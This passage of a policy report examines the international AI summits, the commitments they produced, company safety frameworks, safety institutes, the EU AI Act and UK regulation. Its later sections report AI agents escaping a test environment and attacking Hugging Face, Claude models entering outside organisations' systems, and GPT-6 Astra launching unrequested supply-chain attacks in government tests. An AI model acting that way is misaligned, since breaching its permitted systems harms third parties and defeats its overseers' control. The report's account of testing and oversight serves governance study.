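| Who pledged | Amount | New at the summit? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance Industries and Jio | $110 billion over seven years | Apparently |
| Adani Group | $100 billion by 2035 | Apparently, but it builds on existing partnerships with Google and Microsoft |
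| Microsoft | $50 billion by 2030, across the Global South | No, according to The Asia Group |
| Google | $15 billion for an AI hub in Visakhapatnam | No, according to The Asia Group |
| Google | Two funds of $30 million each, for government and science | Yes |
| Investors led by Blackstone | $600 million for a controlling stake in Neysa, an Indian cloud company | Apparently |
| India Deep Tech Alliance | $1 billion over three years | Unclear, as it is part of a larger pool of $2.5 billion |

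"Apparently" here means that neither Nolan nor The Asia Group identifies the pledge as an older one. The company might have spent as much without the summit, since large companies often save announcements for events where the prime minister will be on stage.

The headline totals need even more caution. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, said he expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* (2026) reports more than $250 billion for infrastructure, plus $20 billion for deep-tech companies. Reliance and Adani account for $210 billion between them, but Reliance's share is spread over seven years and Adani's over roughly a decade. If they spent evenly, they would invest only about $50 billion in the first two years. The rest of Vaishnaw's total would have to come from other investors, and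 the other pledges in the table are too small or too slow to cover it.

Nearly all of this money is commercial investment, most of it in India, and it will not fund a data centre in a country such as Malawi. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called at the summit for a global AI fund of $3 billion, about 3% of what Adani alone had pledged, but the declaration does not mention one.

### Why the New Delhi count rose from 88 to 91

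India had planned to publish the declaration on Friday 20 February, the last day of the summit, but postponed publication to Saturday to gain more signatories. Vaishnaw told reporters on Friday that more than 70 governments and organisations had endorsed it and that he hoped to pass 80 (eNCA, *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories*, 2026).

On Saturday India announced 88 endorsers of the declaration, comprising 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the following days, bringing the total to 91, according to the ministry's explanation in IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). A copy of the declaration on an Indian embassy's website lists 89 endorsers,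 including Bangladesh but not yet Costa Rica or Guatemala. The two organisations on it are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The final total is therefore 89 countries and two organisations, rather than the "91 countries" given in some reports.

The Week reported on 21 February that the United States, China and the United Kingdom were among the first 88 endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration (*88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The official list doesn't date each endorsement, so the three governments may have agreed at any point up to that day. Three Gulf states endorsed the declaration: Oman, Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

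### Four texts on risk

The change in subject is easiest to see in what governments wrote about danger.

| Text | Wording | What it refers to | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Misuse of frontier AI, or loss of control over it | 28 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | "severe risks" | Help with chemical or biological weapons, and AI that evades human oversight | 27 |
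| Paris statement, 2025 | "the risks of AI to information integrity" | Not explained | 58 |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | "potential security aspects" | Not explained | 89 |

The summits' language on safety became more specific at Seoul, then weakened sharply in Paris. Governments there still praised the earlier safety work but added nothing to it.

In New Delhi, governments agreed that understanding these "security aspects" better "remains important". They recognised voluntary measures led by industry and policies that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "harm" or "human rights". It also does not mention Bletchley, Seoul or Paris, or the promises companies made in 2024.

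### Was safety dropped, or did the agenda grow?

Critics think the summits abandoned their original purpose, which, according to TIME, was to help governments coordinate against threats from advanced AI. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, dismissed the New Delhi text as generic and voluntary, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. The wording of the four texts largely supports these critics. Frontier AI had no other forum when the series began, whereas many organisations already promote the use of AI in health and farming.

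Others see the change as a correction. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, welcomed a shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. Brookings makes a more careful case, attributing the new emphasis to a widespread desire to take part in AI and a fear of being excluded by high costs, regulation or systems that don't suit local needs. A government whose hospitals lack reliable electricity and whose citizens speak languages that chatbots handle badly has good reason to put those problems first, and few ways to influence how a laboratory in California tests a model.

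Brookings adds that safety was still discussed at the summit, outside the declaration. Bengio presented the new edition of the International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, and several groups held sessions on testing, though these didn't require ministers to agree to anything. The Asia Group reports that 15 research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI to work on safety.

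The two views are partly compatible. The summits gave developing countries the broader agenda they needed, but governments did not have to remove the passages on severe risk to do this. Ministers at Seoul had covered both severe risks and development in one text, and the hosts in Paris and New Delhi could have done the same.

### Did weaker wording buy wider support?

More countries signed after governments removed the alarming parts of the text, but comparing the totals is misleading because the guest lists changed too. Britain invited only 27 other countries to Bletchley in 2023, and all of them endorsed the declaration, including the United States and China, which both accepted the word "catastrophic". More than 100 countries took part in Paris, and 58 signed. The Bletchley declaration, which had the strongest warning, was therefore endorsed by the largest share of the countries present.

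Paris is also a poor example of a summit gaining support by weakening its wording. Its statement covered severe risk much less than the Bletchley Declaration did, but two of the most important governments in the summit series refused to sign it. Neither is known to have objected that it was too alarming.

Comparing Paris with New Delhi is more useful because both hosts sought many signatures. Of the 58 states that signed in Paris, 51 also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and 38 others joined them. The New Delhi text omits the Paris references to human rights, gender equality, market concentration and the UN's work on AI governance. It adds respect for "national sovereignty" and labels almost every initiative voluntary. The Asia Group argues that non-binding frameworks made it easier for a diverse group of countries to take part. The new endorsers included Cuba, Iran, Israel, Russia and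 the United States, and a text that all five can accept is unlikely to commit any of them to much.

The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration even though Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, told the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Brookings suggests that Washington may accept cooperation as long as it is voluntary and creates no new international body. The United States also had a diplomatic reason to please India, the host, which joined the American-led group on chip and AI supply chains, Pax Silica, on the last day of the summit.

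Weaker wording probably won support in New Delhi, but the important concessions seem to have been on rights and global governance, because the Paris text had already dropped the specific language on severe risk. Proving this would require the negotiating drafts, which would show who asked for each change and when. Even so, seven states that had signed in Paris, including Nigeria and South Africa, did not endorse the New Delhi text, and neither did the African Union Commission.

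Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi declaration is harder to explain in this way. Britain had rejected the Paris statement a year earlier because it offered too little of practical use on global governance, and the New Delhi declaration offered less.

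## Have the summit commitments been kept?

Governments and companies have kept some of their main summit promises but not others. The scientific report that governments agreed to support at Bletchley appears regularly, and their testing institutes work together. But ten months after the deadline, eight of the 20 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments had not published a safety framework for severe risks. Governments also never produced the shared risk thresholds that ministers had foreseen at Seoul.

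| Promise | Made by | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support an international scientific report | Governments, 2023 | None | Kept, with full editions in 2025 and 2026 |
| Build a network of AI safety institutes | Ten governments and the EU, 2024 | None | Kept, under a new name since December 2025 |
| Develop proposals for shared risk thresholds | 27 governments and the EU, 2024 | February 2025 | Missed |
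| Publish a safety framework | AI companies, 2024 | February 2025 | 12 of 20 by December 2025 |
| Hold back a model if its risks stay too high | AI companies, 2024 | Always applies | Six of 20 had written rules for both development and deployment by December 2025 |
| Publish findings on how people use AI | AI companies, 2026 | June 2027 | Not yet due |

Non-profit organisations have done most of the checking on whether summit commitments were kept. Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and campaigners, promised in *Building Momentum* to track past and future commitments. It did so a week after the New Delhi summit and nearly two years after the Seoul summit.

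### Who published a safety framework?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, keeps the most useful count of companies that have published safety frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 that had done so by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR is not a detached observer, since it proposed such frameworks in 2023, but anyone can check whether a company has published one.

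Six signatories had published nothing, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. They include all three Chinese signatories and the only European one, Mistral. Inflection has a partial excuse, because most of its staff had moved to Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit. G42, which is based in Abu Dhabi like the Technology Innovation Institute, did publish a framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

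Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral complained that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). That does not explain why Mistral has no framework, since Meta published one while it was releasing its models openly.

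Mistral may have written a safety framework without publishing it. It has signed the EU's code of practice, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that signatories must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. An unpublished framework could satisfy the code, but the companies promised at Seoul to publish theirs.

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, judged the companies more strictly and counted more failures. A week after the Paris summit, it concluded that most of the original 16 signatories had missed at least one part of the promise. It named Meta and xAI as well as Mistral, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short on Safety Promises* (2025). xAI had published only a draft by then.

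The Seoul summit probably had less influence on Anthropic and OpenAI than on other companies, because the commitments mostly described what those two already did. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, as METR's *Published company policies* records, and OpenAI followed that December. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in the first eleven days of February 2025, just before or during the Paris summit, which is hard to explain without the deadline. Smaller developers such as Naver and Cohere had little other reason to write a framework, because neither the EU nor California had finished its rules. Velasco and colleagues add that the summits strengthened safety teams inside the companies, which is plausible but difficult to check from outside.

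### What did reviewers find in the frameworks?

Stelling and her co-authors at the French non-profit SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies in six categories, one of which was the quality of their safety frameworks. The table shows both results.

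| Company | SaferAI score, 2025 | Expert grade for safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded |
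| Z.ai | No framework | D- |
| Mistral | No framework | F |

Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, so the percentages look worse than they are. A more useful benchmark is the 54% a company would score by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. The median score is 18%, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use.

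Vagueness is the biggest problem for anyone checking the Seoul promises. The law firm Freshfields understood the companies to have promised details of their thresholds before the Paris summit, but METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in only nine of the 12 frameworks. All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, because they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Nearly all also lacked a process for finding risks they had not already listed.

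xAI shows how little a threshold means if the company can remove it. Its draft framework contained specific limits, and Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's limits on cyberattack tests. The final framework, published in August, no longer included them. xAI had also released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although it had committed to sharing its results.

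Oversight is weak too. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and none promised to let external testers publish their findings without interference. G42 did better here than most American companies, promising annual external audits and a committee in charge of AI risk. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, so G42's third place deserves some caution.

SaferAI scored only what companies had written, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than on paper. The Future of Life Institute's expert reviewers also looked at conduct, but the institute campaigns on AI risk, and Axios points out that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Despite these limits, the two groups found many of the same gaps.

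### How many companies promised to stop?

The most demanding Seoul promise was to stop work on a model whose risks stay too high. METR found that nine of the 12 frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six of the 20 signatories had both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The experts who graded the companies in 2026 judged that four of those six (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) had weakened or voided their pledges to pause. For example, OpenAI had allowed itself to adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do, an exception the Seoul text does not contain. If each company may relax its rules when a rival does, one careless developer can lower the standard for all of them.

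### Testing the promise in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety policy with version 3.0. The earlier version committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

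Anthropic explained its reasons publicly, so it seems to have followed the procedure agreed at Seoul for changing a policy, while giving up much of the substance. Proving that it broke the promise would still require evidence that it developed or released a model whose risks exceeded its own thresholds. But its policy now permits something that the Seoul text rules out. Competition best explains the decision, and the summit promise was too weak to prevent it.

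OpenAI's decisions later that year look more like what governments had hoped for. During testing and training in 2026, its AI agents had repeatedly gone beyond the computer systems they had permission to use. OpenAI then made several decisions:

- In August it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026).
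- On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its framework. The public version refuses advanced requests for help with hacking.
- Later in September it paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).
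- On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it.

The August pause was consistent with OpenAI's own framework, which requires safeguards during development as well as before release once a model reaches the "Critical" level. OpenAI had said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. The September release was also consistent with the approach of the Seoul text, because OpenAI itself judged that its safeguards were good enough.

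Outside pressure may have contributed to the later decisions. A US senator had opened an inquiry into one of the incidents by mid-September, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also had a commercial reason for caution, since customers are unlikely to trust an agent that ignores its limits. Nobody outside the company can say how much each of these influenced the decisions. The Seoul promise probably had little influence, because OpenAI's framework predates it and the incidents alone gave the company reason to stop.

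These pauses also weaken Anthropic's argument a little. OpenAI stopped some of its work while its competitors continued, and still released a leading model in September. But a pause of a few weeks sets a company back far less than an open-ended one, so OpenAI's experience doesn't settle whether a company would stop for a year.

The US government intervened more forcefully in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend its new model, Fable 5, on national security grounds. The order came within days of the model's public release (Future of Life Institute). The Bletchley and Seoul texts had not given any government that kind of power.

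Law is also taking over part of the summit promise's role. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates the framework it has published, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. These fines give companies a new reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a vague framework lowers the risk of being fined.

### Governments never agreed on thresholds

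The proposals that ministers at Seoul had hoped for did not appear in Paris, and the New Delhi Declaration does not address the subject.

Lawmakers have since left most of the work of defining risk thresholds to companies. Under the EU's code of practice, each company defines its own levels of risk, which must be measurable and include at least one that its model has not reached. California requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use. It does define a catastrophic risk, roughly as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition is a useful measure of harm, but it does not specify which capabilities make a model that dangerous, and no other government has to follow it.

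The excerpts that METR collected show that the companies do not share thresholds. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with the harm expected in a world without generative AI. G42 asks whether a model could help someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold and stay below another's, even if both companies tested it honestly. Shared thresholds would have allowed governments to compare the results.

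Agreeing on thresholds would have been hard in any case. Scientists still disagree about how to measure the help a model gives, and any numerical threshold would favour some developers over others. But governments did not publish even a rejected proposal, which suggests that the topic lost its sponsor when a host with other priorities took over the summit.

### The International AI Safety Report

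The scientific report is the Bletchley summit's clearest success and would probably not exist without the summit. Yoshua Bengio and his team published an interim version in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* noted. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. The team also published two shorter updates in late 2025 because the technology was changing too fast for a yearly report.

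Ninety-six experts contributed to the 2025 edition, and more than 100 to the next. They review the published research on what general-purpose AI can do, which risks it creates and how well the available safeguards work. An advisory panel comments on drafts, but the independent experts decide the content. Thirty countries, including China, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and the United States, nominated members of the 2025 panel, as did the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. A government that nominates an expert does not thereby endorse every finding, although news reports often call the nominating countries "backers".

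The United States withdrew its support from the 2026 edition of the report. TIME reported that American officials had commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. Researchers based in the United States still contributed, so the loss was mainly political. It matters because most of the companies that build the most capable models are American, and they can more easily dismiss a report that their own government has not accepted.

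The report's influence is difficult to trace because it contains no policy recommendations. The best documented case is in California, where the expert group that advised the governor on frontier AI in 2025 cited the report as evidence. The state legislature then drew on the group's advice for the law on safety frameworks. Researchers who met in Singapore in April 2025 also used the report as the starting point for a list of priorities for safety research. Both examples are modest, and there is no comparable evidence that a national government changed its policy because of the report. The United Nations has since set up its own scientific panel, which will compete with the report for experts and attention.

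### The network of AI safety institutes

The governments that signed the Seoul Statement of Intent had promised little, but they created a network. It held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and the Gulf states were not among them.

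The network has run three joint testing exercises, which mainly taught the institutes how to test:

1. **One model, several testers (November 2024).** Institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. Small differences in how they set up the tests changed the results, so two governments could have reached different conclusions about the same model.
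2. **Ten languages (results in June 2025).** Institutes tested two openly available models with harmful requests in languages from Farsi to Kiswahili. The safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English. The testers also found that people still had to check the work of AI systems that marked the answers.
3. **AI agents (July 2025).** This exercise covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. It showed that testers need to read the record of an agent's steps, because its final answer can hide how it got there.

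These findings are useful, and no institute could have made the first one alone. But the exercises used models that were already public, so they could not affect the models' release. In late 2024, the British and American institutes came closer to what governments had described at Bletchley by jointly testing new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, under their own agreements with the companies.

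Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and narrowed its work to threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime. In June, the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The international network of institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with Britain as its coordinator.

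The new title accurately describes the three exercises, and it suits a group whose members disagree about which risks matter. A shared testing method is useful both to a government that worries about loss of control and to one that mainly wants its companies to sell more AI abroad. This probably helps explain why the United States stayed in the network even as it withdrew support for the scientific report.

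## What governance models do the European Union and the United Kingdom promote?

The European Union regulates AI through one detailed law backed by fines. The United Kingdom has no general AI law and relies on existing regulators, plus a state institute that tests models with the developers' consent. Each hopes other countries will follow its example. The EU can influence them by setting conditions for companies that want to sell to its 450 million people. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) points out that Britain lacks that market power, as well as America's direct influence over the AI industry and China's economic weight. Britain has depended more on expertise and on bringing governments together.

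### How the AI Act sorts uses of AI

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It classifies AI systems mainly by their use and sets stricter requirements for those that could do more harm to health, safety or fundamental rights.

| Class | Examples | What the law requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; making sexual images of people without their consent | Nobody may sell or use the system | February 2025; December 2026 for the sexual images |
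| High-risk, stand-alone | Hiring, credit assessment, education, law enforcement | Risk management, records, human oversight and checks before sale | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, part of a regulated product | Medical devices, machinery | Similar duties, combined with product-safety rules | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content | 2 August 2026 |
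| Everything else | Spam filters | Almost nothing specific | – |

The EU AI Act treats hiring as a high-risk use, so a company that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to look for bias in its training data, keep technical records and design the software so that a person can overrule it. The company must check that the software meets these requirements before selling it. Some customers, such as public authorities, must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they use it. The European Commission has drafted a form for this assessment and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

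A company that breaks one of the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). For most other breaches, the limit is €15 million or 3%.

### Why the high-risk rules are late

The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and delayed them by 16 months. It also gave makers of regulated products an extra year, until August 2028.

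FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, explains that the delay gives the EU time to finish technical standards and guidelines and to set up national authorities. The law firm Lewis Silkin adds in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) that the delay was also meant to reduce the burden on business. FEDIL's reason is hard to dispute, because the Act tells a company to manage risk adequately, but the company needs a standard to know what an inspector will accept. Still, the EU set the original deadline itself, and because the EU missed it, a job applicant whom an algorithm wrongly rejects in 2027 will have fewer protections.

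The Omnibus loosened some rules but also added the ban on sexual deepfakes, and National Law Review warns companies against treating the package as a broad pause. On the first day of the ban, the Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services.

### Separate rules for general-purpose models

A large language model can write a poem, rank job applicants or help a hacker, so it doesn't fit into a class based on use. The EU's AI Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, in force since August 2025. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission's guidelines define these as models that can generate language and took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train. Their developers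 must document how the model works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The Act places stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes a model has this risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower threshold. These developers must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

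The code of practice helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, while Elon Musk's AI company accepted only the safety and security chapter and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments differ mainly in that they placed no obligations on companies that did not sign.

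### What the Commission can do to a foreign company

The AI Act covers anyone who puts a model on the EU market, including developers based outside the EU, such as in California.

For the first year, the Commission could not punish developers of general-purpose models. That changed on 2 August 2026. The European Commission describes technical talks with a company as its "first tool of choice". If these are not enough, the Commission's AI Office can take stronger steps:

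1. It can demand information. A company that refuses can be fined for the refusal alone, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.
2. It can ask for access to the model and evaluate it.
3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of global turnover, or restrict or withdraw the model from the market.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

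In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The European Commission wrote to both companies in October, and on 6 November it asked them how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

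Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. A Commission official argued that the law can apply if a model breaks out and affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the escape could also be treated as evidence that OpenAI had assessed its risks badly. If the Commission loses this argument, the Act will have a serious gap, because a model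 can do damage before it goes on sale.

### What EU officials told the summits

The AI Act was still under negotiation when governments met at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, called for independent scientists, common safety standards and a system for reporting serious incidents in her speech there. The EU now uses versions of all three to supervise advanced models.

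By the Paris summit in February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was also promoting Europe as a place to invest. She defended the AI Act as replacing 27 sets of national rules with one, promised to cut red tape and announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus nine months later. EU officials still supported the law, but they had begun to say it should cost businesses less.

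EU officials have again argued for international rules. In November 2026, Virkkunen said that the EU was seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. She pointed out that incidents like the Hugging Face attack often cross borders. She did not mention the AI summits as a forum, although the next one was seven months away.

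### The Council of Europe's treaty

The EU has also supported the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. Countries outside Europe can also join the treaty. Von der Leyen presented the EU's signature as the AI Act going global, according to Eunews (2024). However, the convention is much looser than the Act, with no list of high-risk uses and no fines. Countries that join promise that AI systems will respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life cycle, and they choose how to achieve this.

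The convention places its firmest obligations on public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party can either apply the convention's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures". The EU and Norway chose to apply them directly, the EU through the AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures. A government can therefore join without placing the same duties on its AI industry as other parties do. The convention does not cover national defence.

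The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories. Fifteen are member states of the Council of Europe, including Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The others are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States, Uruguay and the EU, which signed on behalf of its own members. China, India and the Gulf states have not signed.

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 and is the only signatory to have done so. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and it was still not in force in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The EU's ratification doesn't count towards those three because the EU is not a member state. Until the convention enters into force, signatories' only duty is not to defeat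 its purpose.

Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, offers two explanations for the delay. Ratification can require a parliamentary vote, legal checks and new national rules, which takes time. Governments may also be wary of the conference of member states that would start work once the treaty took effect. The conference could gradually define what the treaty's vague promises mean, though it could not punish anyone. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the result "expressive hard law", because governments gain the reputation of having joined a binding treaty before it requires much of them.

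The AI summits seem to have had little effect on the convention. Canada and Japan signed it on 11 February 2025, the last day of the Paris summit, but the summit may just have been a convenient occasion. Seven of the 15 European signatories are candidates for EU membership, which gives them a stronger reason to sign than the summits do.

### Britain regulates uses and tests models

Britain usually leaves AI to the regulators that already supervise each industry. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans answers to the Financial Conduct Authority, and to the Information Commissioner's Office for its handling of personal data. In a July 2022 paper, the government summed up the principle as regulating "the use of AI rather than the technology itself". It told regulators to focus on high risks and to prefer guidance to new legal duties.

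In its 2021 AI strategy, the government acknowledged that this approach could lead regulators to contradict each other or duplicate each other's work. Four of them had already set up a forum to coordinate. But none of the regulators was responsible for overseeing developers of general-purpose models, and the release of ChatGPT made that gap much harder to ignore.

The British government responded with the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, rather than a law. Its researchers use several methods:

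- They put automated sets of questions and tasks to a model to measure what it can do.
- Specialists try to get past its safeguards, a practice known as red-teaming.
- Researchers compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help.
- They give AI agents long assignments in simulated computer networks and record each step.

The institute also publishes Inspect, free software for running such tests, so other governments can repeat its methods without building their own tools.

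Labour promised during the 2024 election campaign to regulate the developers of the most powerful models. Ritchie and colleagues found that it had not done so by 2025, and the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 still listed no bill on frontier AI. Britain declined to sign the Paris statement partly because it had too little practical content, but Britain's own approach still leaves it to the company to stop a dangerous release.

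### What happened when the institute tested GPT-6 Astra

A 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how much the institute can learn when a developer agrees to cooperate. OpenAI gave the institute a pre-release version and switched off the filters that block requests for help with hacking. The institute then watched what the model did in a simulated network.

In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an attack nobody had asked for on targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did the same in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Because the filters were off, these figures do not describe what ordinary customers would experience, but they show a tendency that testing only the public version might have missed.

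The institute had no legal power to require OpenAI to provide the model, remove the filters or delay the release. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, and the institute reported its results on 28 September, though it may have warned OpenAI privately before then. The decision to release was OpenAI's, and another developer could have refused the test without breaking British law.

### Which countries copied them?

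The idea of a state testing institute spread quickly after the Bletchley summit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists ten countries and the EU as members of the international network of institutes by September 2024, though some of them had not yet opened an institute. The summits are a good explanation for this spread, since they gave governments a deadline for announcing something and a group to join. An institute is also easy to copy because it needs a budget and researchers but no new law.

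The EU's approach has spread more slowly. South Korea has a law with some similar features, and Vietnam passed one in December 2025 that also sorts AI systems by risk. Brazil's Senate approved a risk-based bill in December 2024, but a Senate vote alone does not make it law. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein take part in the EU's single market and normally adopt its market rules. Candidates for EU membership must align their laws with the EU's before they join.

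The summits explain little of the AI Act's influence on other countries' laws. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and Brazilian senators were already working on their bill before the Bletchley summit. Market access is a better explanation for the EU's neighbours than for Brazil or Vietnam. Under EU data protection law, a country with strong enough rules can receive personal data from Europe more easily, which gives other countries a reason to copy those rules. The AI Act offers no such benefit, since a Brazilian company that sells hiring software in Europe must meet the Act's requirements regardless of Brazilian law. Brazil's lawmakers may still borrow from the Act because it is a detailed text that their own companies will have to learn anyway, but that is a weaker incentive.

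### Cost, delay and consent

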